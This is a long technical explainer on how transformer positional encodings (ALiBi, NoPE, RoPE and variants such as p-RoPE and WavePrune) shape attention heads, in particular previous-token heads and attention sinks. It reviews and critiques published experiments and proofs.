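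The steep heads described as partly blind are short-range almost entirely because of their slopes, not because of rounding. In BLOOM's steepest head, a token 124 places back would have about $10^{-38}$ times the weight of the current one even with perfect arithmetic. Capping the penalty, which prevents weights from rounding to zero, left validation loss almost unchanged and did not clearly improve results on either password test.

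At the other end of the range, many heads attend to the beginning of the text. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, reports that 31 to 44 percent of heads in four BLOOM models do this. In BLOOM-1b7, most heads gave the first token either almost none or more than 80 percent of their attention. The heads that attended to the beginning were mainly numbers 9 to 15 of the 16 in each layer.

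A gentle distance penalty makes it easy for a head to attend to the first token, although Schallon attributes this pattern to steep penalties. The paper's list of slopes shows that the penalty gets gentler as the head number rises, from 0.71 in head 0 to 0.0039 in head 15. At 100 tokens, the penalty is 71 points in head 0 and 0.39 points in head 15, so the first token would need a very large content logit to attract head 0 from that distance.

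Schallon calls these heads collapsed and treats them as damaged. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) instead explains attention to the first token as a way to keep a model from mixing the other tokens' information too much. Attention sinks also occur under other encodings, so ALiBi cannot be their only cause, though its slopes may still determine which heads become sinks.

### Why one NoPE head is not enough

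Without a penalty, even the preference for nearby tokens disappears. Barbero and colleagues prove that a single NoPE head cannot reliably attend to the previous token, using a text of three tokens: a start token followed by the same word twice. The two copies have the same vector and therefore the same key. From the second copy, let $a$ be the logit of each copy and $b$ the logit of the start token. The weight of the previous token is then

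$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{b}+2e^{a}} = \frac{1}{e^{b-a}+2} < \frac{1}{2}.$$

A previous-token head must be able to bring this weight as close to 1 as required, so no choice of query and key matrices can produce one. A longer run of the same word lowers the limit, because the $n$ copies must share the attention equally and each receives less than $1/n$.

Repetition shortens the proof, but the same limit holds for ordinary sentences. A first-layer NoPE head attending from "again" gives "dog" the same weight in "Dog bites man again" and "Man bites dog again", so it cannot pick out the previous token in both sentences.

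The proof applies to a head "operating in isolation", whose input vectors contain no information about position. This is always true in the first layer, where Barbero and colleagues found one of Gemma 7B's previous-token heads. Without RoPE, Gemma could not have such a head there.

The limit also affects induction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research. In transformers with two attention layers, previous-token heads formed in the first layer and induction heads in the second. Replacing the previous-token head's scores with attention to exactly the preceding token recovered 99 percent of the difference in loss under study. A two-layer NoPE model cannot form this arrangement, because its first layer has no position information for a previous-token head to use. It would need an earlier layer to produce that information.

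### Position from the causal mask

The extra information can come from the causal mask. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi et al., 2023) proves that the first layer of a NoPE decoder can write each token's absolute position into its vector. It also proves that heads in later layers can use these positions to add to the logit a term that depends only on the offset.

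A simple way to count tokens is to have one head attend evenly from each token to itself and all earlier tokens. The value is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. At position $i$, the head averages one 1 and $i-1$ zeros, so its output is $1/i$. The feed-forward network can then turn $1/i$ into $i$ and $i^2$.

A second-layer head can now look for position $i-1$. Its positional logit could be

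$$-s(i-1-j)^2 = -s(i-1)^2 + 2s(i-1)j - sj^2,$$

where $s$ sets the strength. The first term on the right is the same for every key and does not affect the softmax. Each of the other two is the product of a number from the query and a number from the key, so a dot product can compute them. With $s = 3$ and equal content, "again" in "Dog bites man again" gives "man" 91 percent of its attention. The head also works for "again again", since the two copies now have different position numbers.

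This does not contradict Barbero and colleagues' proof, which concerns a head that receives identical vectors for identical words, because here the first layer has made the vectors different. Barbero and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that it is practical, because the proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues relies on the universal approximation theorem. That theorem guarantees that a large enough feed-forward network can approximate the required function, but not that training will find such a network or that one of ordinary size will be precise enough.

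The count becomes harder to read as the text grows, so numerical precision matters. The outputs at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by about one millionth. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values differ by 0.4 to 0.8 percent, so a single coordinate would usually round both outputs to the same number. A model can spread the signal over many coordinates, but adjacent positions still become hard to distinguish.

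Haviv and colleagues' probe found position information in the middle of a NoPE model but not in its first layer, which agrees with both proofs. But the probe recovered only approximate positions, and a previous-token head needs a difference of exactly one. An estimate that a token is near position 500 might not be precise enough for a head to find token 499.

Some position information appears even without training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) fed random vectors to causal transformers whose weights were random and frozen. A probe could still estimate each token's position, and its error fell as the number of layers grew. A head that attends evenly averages more vectors at later positions, so its output varies less. If the vectors are independent and each coordinate has variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $i$ tokens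 has variance $\sigma^2/i$. *LEDiT* (2025), which studies image generators without positional encoding, proves under similar assumptions that the variance of causal attention's output encodes position. This signal needs no start token, but it depends on varied inputs, so it disappears when the text is one repeated word.

The same averaging makes nearby tokens similar. At position 100, a head that attends evenly averages 100 vectors, and 99 of them also went into the average at position 99. For independent random vectors of high dimension, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions $i$ and $j < i$ is about $\sqrt{j/i}$, which is 0.995 for positions 100 and 99 and 0.71 for positions 100 and 50. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes position information to this kind of similarity between nearby tokens. A later head that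 attends to similar vectors would then favour recent tokens, much like an ALiBi head. It would also share ALiBi's problem of favouring the current token over the previous one, because every token is most similar to itself.

These results explain how a NoPE model can get position information, but not which method it learns in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns in trained models and found that NoPE's were closest to those of the T5 bias, which suggests that NoPE models learn to use relative position. However, the comparison uses only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, one from each model, so a single shared pattern could make two models score as similar even if their other heads differ.

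*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that when the training data favoured certain positions, models with sinusoidal vectors or RoPE could learn a preference for either end of the sequence, but the NoPE model with a causal mask learned a preference only for the beginning. The existence proofs do not predict this limit. The paper argues that the mask does not simply imitate a positional encoding, because an imitation should work at any position. It proposes instead that repeated causal attention pulls information towards earlier tokens.

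That result makes previous-token heads look difficult for a NoPE model to learn, since they depend on recent tokens. Language modelling may provide a stronger incentive to learn them. The shuffling test by Haviv and colleagues showed that their NoPE decoder made some use of order. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) notes that specialists knew why decoders with several layers can do without an encoding before the rise of large language models. But neither the probe by Haviv and colleagues nor the attention comparison by Kazemnejad and colleagues identifies a previous-token head in a trained NoPE model. The models may use order through broader preferences for recent tokens, spread over several heads and layers.

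## Which rotary frequencies do heads use?

RoPE gives every head the same range of frequencies, whereas ALiBi gives each head one fixed slope. Training determines how much each RoPE head uses each frequency. A head uses a frequency when its queries and keys both have some length in the matching pair of coordinates. If either vector has almost no length there, the pair hardly affects the logit.

Gemma 7B has 128 pairs per head, numbered from 0, and uses the standard base, so each pair turns about 7 percent more slowly than the one before. The table shows five of these pairs for a query and a key that point the same way before rotation. The last four columns give the cosine of the angle between the query and the key at different offsets.

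| Pair | Radians per token | Tokens per full turn | Offset 1 | Offset 10 | Offset 100 | Offset 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 0.54 | −0.84 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 32 | 0.1 | 63 | 0.995 | 0.54 | −0.84 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 628 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.54 | −0.84 |
| 96 | 0.001 | 6,283 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.54 |
| 127 | 0.00011 | 58,500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.994 |

The fastest pair separates neighbouring tokens well but is useless for recognising a distant word. Its match is 0.86 at offset 100 and −0.78 at offset 103, so three extra tokens would flip its sign. The slowest pair hardly distinguishes neighbours, but it keeps 98 percent of the match after 2,000 tokens and 64 percent after 8,192, the context length of Gemma 7B. Within that length, 100 of the 128 pairs complete at least one full turn.

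### Most of the length lies in slow pairs

Barbero and colleagues ran Gemma 7B on ten Shakespeare quotations and measured the average length of the queries and keys in each rotary pair of dimensions, averaging over the 16 heads in each layer. In every layer, queries and keys were much longer in the slowest-rotating pairs than in the others. They had noticeable length in the fast-rotating pairs mainly in the first and last layers.

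The pattern hardly depends on the text. Italian, Chinese, Python code and sums of large numbers all produced query vectors of similar length. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, were not concentrated in the same coordinates, so rotation is the likely cause.

Llama 3.1 8B, which has 64 pairs per head and a base of 500,000, also favours slow pairs. Its queries and keys are long in pairs that turn at about 0.0003 radians per token or slower, while the threshold in Gemma is about 0.0006. These slow pairs make up three eighths of Llama's pairs but only a fifth of Gemma's. Barbero and colleagues suggest that a higher base helps by giving the model more pairs that are slow enough.

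Layer averages hide exceptions such as two of the 16 heads in Gemma's first layer, which used the fast pairs far more than the rest, especially in their keys. Both are positional heads. Head 5 attends from each token to itself, and head 8 to the previous token. A self-attending head in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B also relied more on fast pairs than the other heads in its group. Barbero and colleagues found that heavy use of the fastest pairs identified positional heads "remarkably" consistently, but they give no error rate.

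### What a long vector contributes

The product of the query's and key's lengths within a pair only sets an upper limit on the pair's contribution to the logit, so length alone does not show how much the pair matters. If the two vectors are at right angles after rotation, the contribution is zero, however long they are. Even a large contribution has no effect on attention if it is the same for every token.

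Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, which attends to the start-of-text marker by default, uses both fast and slow rotary pairs. Its keys have noticeable norm in the fastest pairs, which let the head detect whether an apostrophe is exactly one token back. The keys also have a high-norm band in the 119th of the 128 pairs, which rotates by about 0.0002 radians per token.

In that slow pair, Barbero and colleagues found that every ordinary token has roughly the same query, (−4.1, 11.3), and key, (11.2, −3.5). The start marker's key is about (−2.5, 1.3). Before rotation, the dot product of an ordinary query is −85.5 with an ordinary key and 24.9 with the start marker's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{256} = 16$ leaves a gap of 6.9 between the two logits. If no other pair contributed, the start marker would receive about 1,000 times as much attention as any ordinary token.

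This preference holds at every offset up to 8,000 tokens, even though the pair turns by about a quarter of a circle over that distance, because of the angles at which the vectors start. With the values above, the contribution stays between 21 and 34 for the start marker and between −141 and −85 for ordinary tokens. The preference would fail only on longer inputs.

Barbero and colleagues describe such slow pairs as channels for semantic information. In this head, the channel carries very little information, since it separates the start marker from everything else but does not distinguish between ordinary words. The long bands in other heads may match words more finely, but their length does not prove it. Barbero and colleagues also note that the medium-speed pairs, though shorter on average, are not zero and may have a role.

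*Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules Are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies very large values in queries and keys, which appear consistently across layers. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, RoPE causes these values, and disturbing them severely harms performance on tasks that depend on information in the prompt. This shows that models need the large values, but not what each one does. In the apostrophe head, for instance, disturbing the slow pair would remove the default attention to the start marker.

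Researchers also disagree about which pairs contain the large values. *WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) associates them with the positional patterns of fast pairs, but the lengths that Barbero and colleagues measured suggest that the largest values are usually in slow pairs, at least in Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Scoring each frequency separately

The positional and semantic scores from the block-swapping test measure more directly what each frequency does. A RoPE logit is a sum over pairs, so Urrutia and colleagues treated each pair as a separate two-dimensional head. They applied the softmax to each pair's logits alone and calculated both scores as before.

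They tested five instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 and 1.5 billion), and Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion). In Gemma 2, they scored every pair in all 208 heads. Slow pairs had high semantic scores, while moderately fast pairs had high positional scores. For the other four models, they show the same analysis for six heads each.

The results also explain the mixed behaviour of the first head in layer 12 of Gemma 2. Most of its key length is in the slowest pairs, which act semantically. The rest is spread over many medium-speed pairs, some of which act positionally, so a single head can use more than one part of the frequency range.

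The fastest pairs did not fit the trend. In some heads, they had both high positional and high semantic scores, which means their attention was nearly even. This seems to conflict with Barbero and colleagues, who link the same frequencies to the sharpest positional heads.

### A model with only one frequency

Scores for trained models show which frequencies correlate with which behaviour. Urrutia and colleagues tested whether the frequency causes the behaviour by training small models from scratch, each with one layer, one head and one frequency. They tried ten frequencies, from 0 to about 0.19 radians per token. A model with frequency 0 has no rotation, so it is equivalent to NoPE.

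The tasks used 16 symbols and 32 integers, and each input had 32 tokens followed by a question. In the index task, the question was a position, and the model had to return the symbol there. In the retrieval task, the question was a symbol, and the model had to return the integer attached to it, regardless of position. Each model trained for 100 passes through 40,960 examples, and the researchers tested it on another 20,480.

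The two tasks needed different frequencies. Index accuracy was high only when the pair turned fast enough, whereas retrieval accuracy was high at low frequencies and fell as the frequency rose. The paper plots these accuracies but does not give the numbers. Because the models differed only in their frequency, it is clear that frequency caused the difference in accuracy, at least in a model this small.

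The index task shows why speed matters for position. Urrutia and colleagues prove that one head can solve it in much the same way as a previous-token head, with identical keys and a query turned towards the requested position. The logit at distance $x$ from that position is then proportional to $\cos(x\theta)$. For the requested position to receive nine times as much attention as its neighbour, the head has to multiply the cosine by

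$$\frac{\ln 9}{1-\cos\theta}.$$

At 0.19 radians per token, the factor is about 120. At 0.00095, the slowest nonzero frequency in the experiment, it is nearly 5 million, far more than training could plausibly reach. The pair also can't turn much faster than 0.19, because at that speed it makes one full turn over the whole input, and at higher speeds distant positions begin to share an angle.

In the retrieval task, rotation makes symbols harder to tell apart. A head with one rotary pair has to place all 16 symbols around a single circle, so neighbouring symbols are 22.5 degrees apart. At 0.19 radians per token, a symbol turns that far in about two tokens and then looks like its neighbour. At 0.0095 radians per token, the same turn takes 41 tokens, which is longer than the input.

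When the frequency was wrong for the task, accuracy depended on where the answer was in the input. With too slow a pair, index accuracy was lowest for answers in the middle. This follows from the formula for the attention weights, because a position in the middle has close competitors on both sides, while one at the end has them on only one. With too fast a pair, retrieval accuracy was highest in the middle. Urrutia and colleagues prove both patterns for idealised heads, although their retrieval proof covers only a simplified version of the task.

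The paper compares the index result with the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models miss information from the middle of a long prompt. The curves look alike, but a large model has many frequencies per head and could compensate for one that is too slow. The experiment therefore suggests a possible cause of the effect but doesn't show that it operates in large models.

Urrutia and colleagues also trained models to find the last occurrence of a repeated symbol, the task that needs both abilities. Models with one frequency could not solve it. Models with two could, if one pair did not rotate and the other rotated slowly. The logit for a token at offset $r$ is then

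$$a = \text{symbol match} + \cos(r\theta_2).$$

The unrotated pair finds both copies of the symbol, and the slow pair favours the nearer one. If $\theta_2$ is too large, nearness can outweigh the match, and the head attends to a recent token with the wrong symbol. With 16 symbols around a circle and 33 tokens, the construction avoids this error for $\theta_2$ up to about 0.012 radians per token.

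Here a slow pair carries information about position, so slow pairs are not always semantic. A head can use a slow pair to determine which of two distant tokens is closer, but not to single out the previous token. The more finely a head must measure distance, the faster the pair it needs.

### Are the fastest pairs sharp or unfocused?

These small models don't settle the disagreement about the fastest pairs, because the experiment tested no frequencies above 0.19 radians per token. In Gemma, about a fifth of the pairs rotate faster than that.

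Cheng and colleagues left some pairs unrotated, and their results suggest that fast pairs produce sharp attention. Across all the slash-dominant heads in their three models, the fastest third of the pairs mattered most and the slowest third least. But a third of the pairs is too large a group to isolate the effect of the few highest frequencies.

The disagreement probably comes from the measurements more than from the models. Urrutia and colleagues score one pair at a time and average over whole sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", which is about six tokens long with its line break. The fastest pair makes a full turn in 6.28 tokens, so every sentence contains nearly one cycle of high and low logits.

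Suppose a pair at 1 radian per token produces logits that oscillate between −2 and 2. Individual tokens' weights then differ by a factor of up to 55, but averages over six-token blocks differ by a factor of only about 1.2. At that ratio, both scores are above 0.98, so the pair looks unfocused even though it strongly distinguishes neighbouring tokens.

A pair with very short queries and keys also gets two high scores. If its logits stay between −0.1 and 0.1, it gives all tokens nearly equal attention. This is probably common, because Barbero and colleagues found that queries and keys are short in the fast pairs of most heads. For those heads, the two papers agree that the fastest pairs contribute almost nothing.

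The test that Urrutia and colleagues ran would also miss the previous-token heads that Barbero and colleagues describe. At the prompt's last token, such a head attends to the token just before it, which is part of the answer and not of any swapped sentence. A better test of the fastest pairs would swap single tokens near the reading token and examine heads already known to attend at one offset.

A previous-token head gets its sharp peak from many rotary pairs combined, so the fastest-rotating pairs can be essential to the head even if they are unfocused when scored alone.

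### Stopping the slowest rotations

If heads use slow pairs because they barely rotate, a model should do just as well when those pairs do not rotate at all. Barbero and colleagues tested this with a variant called $p$-RoPE, where $p$ is the fraction of pairs that still rotate:

$$\theta_t = \begin{cases} 10000^{-2t/d} & \text{if } t < p\,d/2,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The scheme is ordinary RoPE at $p = 1$ and NoPE at $p = 0$. Setting $p = 0.75$ stops Gemma's slowest 32 pairs from rotating. The fastest of these would otherwise make 1.3 turns over 8,192 tokens, so the change matters for distant tokens.

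Barbero and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters from scratch, once on English Wikipedia and once on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. Every run had 10,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on held-out text.

| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
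| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| Slowest quarter unrotated (0.75-RoPE) | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Fastest quarter unrotated | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Partial rotation of 75 percent | 4.4537 | 6.4562 |
| Slowest three quarters unrotated (0.25-RoPE) | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |

Partial rotation, an older method, also leaves some coordinates of each query and key unrotated. Barbero and colleagues consider it similar to $p$-RoPE but think their own choice of which coordinate pairs to rotate is better motivated.

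Stopping the slowest quarter of the frequencies lowered perplexity by 0.5 percent on Wikipedia and 0.01 percent on FlanV2. The gain on FlanV2 is too small to be meaningful by itself, and the gain on Wikipedia is about a twentieth of the gap between RoPE and NoPE. The paper gives only one result per setting, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

The ranking gives slightly better support. Five of the seven settings have similar results, and 0.75-RoPE is the best of these on both datasets. If the order of the five were random, a setting chosen in advance would have a 1 in 25 chance of coming first on both. This makes a small improvement plausible but far from certain. The experiment gives much stronger support to the more modest claim that rotating the slowest quarter of the frequencies is unnecessary at this context length.

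Models may not need the fast pairs, since the controls without them performed almost as well as ordinary RoPE. Stopping the fastest quarter, which left no pair faster than 0.1 radians per token, also lowered perplexity slightly on Wikipedia, from 4.4627 to 4.4592, and raised it by only 0.4 percent on FlanV2. These models may have built previous-token heads from slower pairs, using queries and keys with larger norms, or used position information from earlier layers. Barbero and colleagues did not examine the heads in these models.

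When only the fastest quarter rotated instead, the model kept 83 percent of RoPE's advantage over NoPE on Wikipedia and 66 percent on FlanV2. The fast pairs therefore matter more than their short lengths in Gemma 7B suggest. But a model can also do without the fastest quarter, so training seems able to substitute one part of the range for another, and a trained head could perhaps have used different frequencies.

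Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so it may hide larger effects on particular tasks. Barbero and colleagues expected unrotated pairs to help most on much longer texts, but lacked the computing resources to test this.

### Keeping only the first turn

WavePrune, the method that Du and colleagues published in October 2026, removes rotation in a different way. It leaves each pair's frequency unchanged but ignores the pair's contribution to the logit beyond its first full turn:

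$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{t\,:\,r\theta_t \le 2\pi} \lVert q_i^{(t)}\rVert\,\lVert k_j^{(t)}\rVert\cos(\varphi_t + r\theta_t).$$

The fastest pair then affects only offsets 0 to 6, while the slowest pairs affect the whole text. In Qwen3-8B, which has 64 pairs per head and a base of 1 million, the method drops the contributions of the 24 fastest pairs for a token 1,000 places back. For a fixed query and key, those contributions average almost exactly zero over each full turn, so dropping them replaces each oscillation with its average.

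The idea comes from faint extra lines in attention maps. Du and colleagues averaged the attention of a previous-token head in Qwen3-8B's first layer over 100 book passages of 4,096 tokens each. Most of the attention was near the main diagonal and peaked at offset 1, but a considerable part went to many larger offsets. The fast pairs caused these "ghost" lines by returning to their peaks, and the lines disappeared when WavePrune removed the later turns.

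This supports the explanation suggested earlier for the faint peaks that Cheng and colleagues found hundreds of tokens back in Qwen2.5. They treat such peaks as possible routes for information, but Du and colleagues regard at least some of them as distractions.

Du and colleagues also prove that some leakage is unavoidable in principle. If all queries are identical and all keys are identical, infinitely many offsets have logits as close as desired to the highest one. The proof divides each pair's circle into a fixed number of arcs. Because the number of combinations of arcs is finite, infinitely many positions must share the same combination. Shifting by the distance between any two of these positions rotates every pair almost back to where it started.

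The theorem has little bearing on texts of ordinary length. With 64 pairs and ten arcs per circle, there are $10^{64}$ combinations, so a near-perfect recurrence could lie far beyond the end of any real text. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and give a stronger version that accounts for how few pairs a head uses heavily. The theorem also does not contradict Barbero and colleagues' proof that a RoPE head can attend to the previous token as precisely as desired, because that proof fixes a maximum length.

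To see whether models need the later turns, Du and colleagues applied the method to five trained models without further training. They tested the models on HELMET, a set of long-context tests that includes recall, question answering and learning from examples in the prompt. The scores are averages for inputs of about 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Ordinary RoPE | First turn only |
|---|---|---|
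| Ministral3-3B | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 38.2 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 38.2 | 35.2 |

Three of the four gains are small. Qwen3-8B had the large one, mainly because recall rose by 6 points and learning from examples rose by 10. Llama 3.1 8B lost 3 points, so later turns are not redundant in every trained model.

Further tests on Qwen3-8B, with inputs of about 32,000 tokens, varied how much rotation each pair kept. The score was highest when each pair kept slightly less than one full turn. It fell sharply when pairs kept much less and moderately when they kept more. In another test, Du and colleagues cut only some of the pairs, starting with the fastest. Performance on learning from examples generally improved as they cut more pairs, up to the fastest 40, with clear jumps at 8, 16 and 24. The remaining 24 pairs rotate too slowly to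 complete a turn within the input, so cutting them has no effect.

These results fit the idea that fast pairs help heads choose among nearby tokens but mostly disturb the choice among distant ones. Two experiments with small models each test one half of this idea. In the first, each number in a sequence was the last three digits of the sum of the previous four, so the model needed only nearby tokens. On inputs of 4,096 tokens, twice the training length, models with WavePrune kept 82.8 percent of their attention on nearby tokens, compared with 76.7 percent for ordinary RoPE. In the second, the model had to recall a seven-digit number from a long passage. With ordinary RoPE, the heads that retrieved the number attended to it in some texts but gave it almost no attention in others. With WavePrune, they attended to it much more consistently.

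Du and colleagues also trained language models from scratch with the cut. They used the GPT-2 design with RoPE, at three sizes up to 774 million parameters, and 2,048-token inputs. At that length, the models had about the same loss as those with ordinary RoPE, so models at this scale can train without the later turns. At 4,096 tokens, the largest model had a loss of 2.95 when trained with the cut and 3.18 when the researchers added the cut only after training. A model trained with ordinary RoPE may therefore come to depend on later turns that it would not otherwise have needed.

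## Do the schemes produce different heads in otherwise identical models?

GPT-2, BLOOM and Llama all have heads that find the previous token, and those heads' matrices differ in ways that seem to depend on the encoding. But the models also differ in size, training data and design. Llama 3 8B has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and BLOOM was trained on many more languages. Some of GPT-2's heads use its query bias to favour recent tokens, while Llama has no such bias. If Llama's heads lack part of GPT-2's mechanism, either the missing bias or the missing position vectors could be the reason.

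Including more published models would help only a little, because each scheme has few well-known examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GPT-2 and BERT as examples of learned vectors, and BLOOM and MPT as examples of ALiBi. Even models with the same encoding can be hard to compare, since BERT reads in both directions and GPT-2 reads only left to right.

A better test is to train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the encoding, and then examine the heads. Developers usually run such comparisons to measure performance. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), the study behind BLOOM's design, compared models trained with learned vectors, RoPE, ALiBi and no encoding. On a set of language tasks, ALiBi averaged 43.70 and RoPE 41.46, with learned vectors in between. These scores favor ALiBi, but they don't show which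 heads the models learned.

### Measuring distance and counting words

Gu and colleagues examined the heads of a small decoder that they trained under six conditions: absolute vectors, the T5 bias, ALiBi, RoPE, NoPE, and a control with random position vectors. The decoder had six layers with 16 heads each. Each head had 16 coordinates, so RoPE had only eight pairs to rotate, compared with 128 in Gemma 7B. Every condition used five random seeds, the same learning rate, and sequences of at most 128 tokens.

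The models learned two tasks on random sequences of words. In the first, the model had to choose which of a set of ranges contained the distance between two trigger words in the sequence, so it had to recognise the words and compare their positions. In the second, the model had to count how many words in the sequence came from a list of 20, so position was irrelevant. The distance task had 100,000 examples and the counting task had 50,000, with 30 percent of each held back for testing.

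The paper gives exact accuracies for RoPE and NoPE and plots the others.

| Encoding | Distance task | Counting task |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 92.64%, the highest | 69.43% |
| Absolute vectors | Second | Slightly impaired |
| ALiBi | Poor | The lowest |
| T5 bias | Failed | Good |
| NoPE | 3.51% | 77.69% |
| Random vectors | Learned only the training examples | Learned only the training examples |

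RoPE scored 8 points below NoPE on the counting task, although Gu and colleagues describe it as nearly matching the best methods. RoPE's flexibility therefore hurt performance somewhat when position didn't matter, though less than ALiBi's fixed penalty did.

They attribute RoPE's higher accuracy on the distance task to its multiplicative logit, in which the effect of distance depends on the words. An additive bias makes the task harder, but not impossible. In the earlier ALiBi example, "again" gave "dog" more attention from one place away than from three. The amount of "dog" in the head's output therefore depends on the distance, and a later layer could learn to infer the distance from it. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that NoPE can also recover positions in principle. The accuracies show how easily this network learned the task with each encoding under this training schedule, not which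 encodings could ever solve it.

### One head does most of the work

Gu and colleagues set the output of each of the models' 96 heads to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy. In the RoPE model trained on the distance task, removing one first-layer head cut accuracy by about 60 percent, while removing any other head made almost no difference. They call this the "single-head deposit pattern". It also appeared in an eight-layer model, but not in RoPE models trained to count.

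The pattern is striking because all the models trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and usually discourages it from relying on any one part. But the paper's phrase "nearly all" of the positional work is a little too strong, because other heads must have carried some information about distance. Whether the 60 percent is relative or in percentage points, the damaged model still got about a third of the answers right, roughly ten times as many as the NoPE model.

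Gu and colleagues' comparison can't show that other encodings spread positional work over many heads, because the models using those encodings had hardly learned to do that work. The study found one critical head in the RoPE model and none in the NoPE model, but the NoPE model was right only 3.51 percent of the time, so it had almost no accuracy to lose when a head was removed. The T5 model also failed the task and the ALiBi model performed poorly, so their results have the same problem, though to a lesser extent for ALiBi.

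The model with absolute vectors is the only good comparison, since it came second on the task. Removing any one of several heads in its early layers clearly reduced accuracy, while removing others hardly mattered. This suggests that RoPE concentrates the work in fewer heads. But removing one head at a time can miss heads that substitute for each other, so the absolute model may have had more useful heads than the test showed.

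### Adding vectors and taking rotations away

In a follow-up experiment, Gu and colleagues added absolute position vectors to the input of the RoPE model. The critical head disappeared from the first layer, where several heads now shared its function, but a similar head emerged deeper in the network. The researchers take this as evidence that RoPE's tendency to concentrate this function in a single head eventually overrides the effect of the added vectors.

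They also tested whether the combined model still used those vectors. At each layer, they removed either the position vector or a random vector of the same length. In a model with absolute vectors alone, removing the position vector did more harm than removing the random one at every layer. In the combined model, this difference disappeared after the second layer. Later layers therefore did not depend on the original vectors, although they may have used a processed version of them, as GPT-2's later heads do.

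Next, they applied RoPE to fewer and fewer heads and left the rest without any encoding. Accuracy on the distance task stayed close to its maximum with only one or two RoPE heads. A simple explanation for the concentration is that the task requires only one relation between two words, so once one head captures it, the others gain little by learning it too.

In some models with both RoPE and NoPE heads, the critical head was in the second or third layer rather than the first. Its location therefore depends on where the network uses RoPE, as well as on the rotation itself.

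The last follow-up used multi-head latent attention, or MLA, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each head computes one match without rotation and another with it, and adds the two:

$$a_{ij} = \hat q_i^\top \hat k_j + (R_i\tilde q_i)^\top(R_j\tilde k_j).$$

The first term can match words at any distance, while the second can respond to position. With this design, no single head was essential. Accuracy was 88.34 percent on the distance task, slightly below RoPE's, and 97.41 percent on the counting task, far above RoPE's.

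Gu and colleagues conclude that the mixture prevents overspecialisation. However, MLA scored almost 20 points more than NoPE on the counting task, even though NoPE has no rotation to interfere, so something else about MLA must have helped. MLA compresses the token vectors before computing queries and keys, and according to the settings table it has eight actual heads, while the other models have 16. Because the experiment changes more than the encoding, it can't show that the unrotated term spread positional processing across heads.

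### Does the mathematics explain the concentration?

Gu and colleagues also present a proof that the pattern is inherent in RoPE. It starts from the effect of one logit on the loss $\ell$, the error that training tries to reduce:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\Bigl(g_{ij} - \sum_{l}\alpha_{il}\,g_{il}\Bigr).$$

Here $g_{ij}$ measures how the loss would change if the head copied more from token $j$. The formula compares that change with the average over all tokens the head attends to.

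The argument then has three steps:

1. Under RoPE, the gradients from examples with the same distance between trigger words add up to more than zero, provided the learning signal is strong enough.
2. Under ALiBi, there are sets of examples whose gradients cancel exactly.
3. As gradients pass back through the layers, any lead that one head has over the others grows exponentially. The leading head in an early layer ends up doing all the positional work.

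The first two steps don't establish a difference between the encodings. The RoPE proof assumes that the learning signal has the same sign in every example, and it never uses the rotation, so the same bound applies to ALiBi under that assumption. The ALiBi proof drops the assumption. It pairs examples that differ only in a part of one word's vector that affects the values but not the queries or keys. The two examples have identical logits and opposite learning signals, so their gradients cancel. The logits would still match between the two examples after rotating the queries and keys, so the same construction works for RoPE.

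The third step also needs more than the proof provides. The lead grows from one layer to the next by at least the factor

$$\frac{1-\delta}{1+\delta}\,(1+\beta),$$

where $\delta$ limits how much a layer can stretch or shrink a gradient, and $\beta$ is the advantage of the leading direction. Growth is guaranteed only if $\beta$ exceeds $2\delta/(1-\delta)$, which is 0.22 when $\delta$ is 0.1. The supporting lemma establishes only that $\beta$ is not negative. The experiments remain good evidence that RoPE concentrated the work on this task, but the mathematics doesn't show that it had to.

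### From two trigger words to ordinary text

Cheng and colleagues found dozens of previous-token heads in each of their three RoPE models, some in the first layer and others more than halfway through the network. A language model uses position in many ways, so concentration on the distance task doesn't imply that a large RoPE model will have only one positional head.

This doesn't rule out a weaker form of concentration, because many heads can attend to the previous token while a particular task relies on only one. Li eliminated induction in three RoPE models by altering a single previous-token head in each, whereas redirecting GPT-2 small's sharpest previous-token head had little effect by itself. This fits the idea that RoPE models depend more on individual heads, but both the interventions and the models differed.

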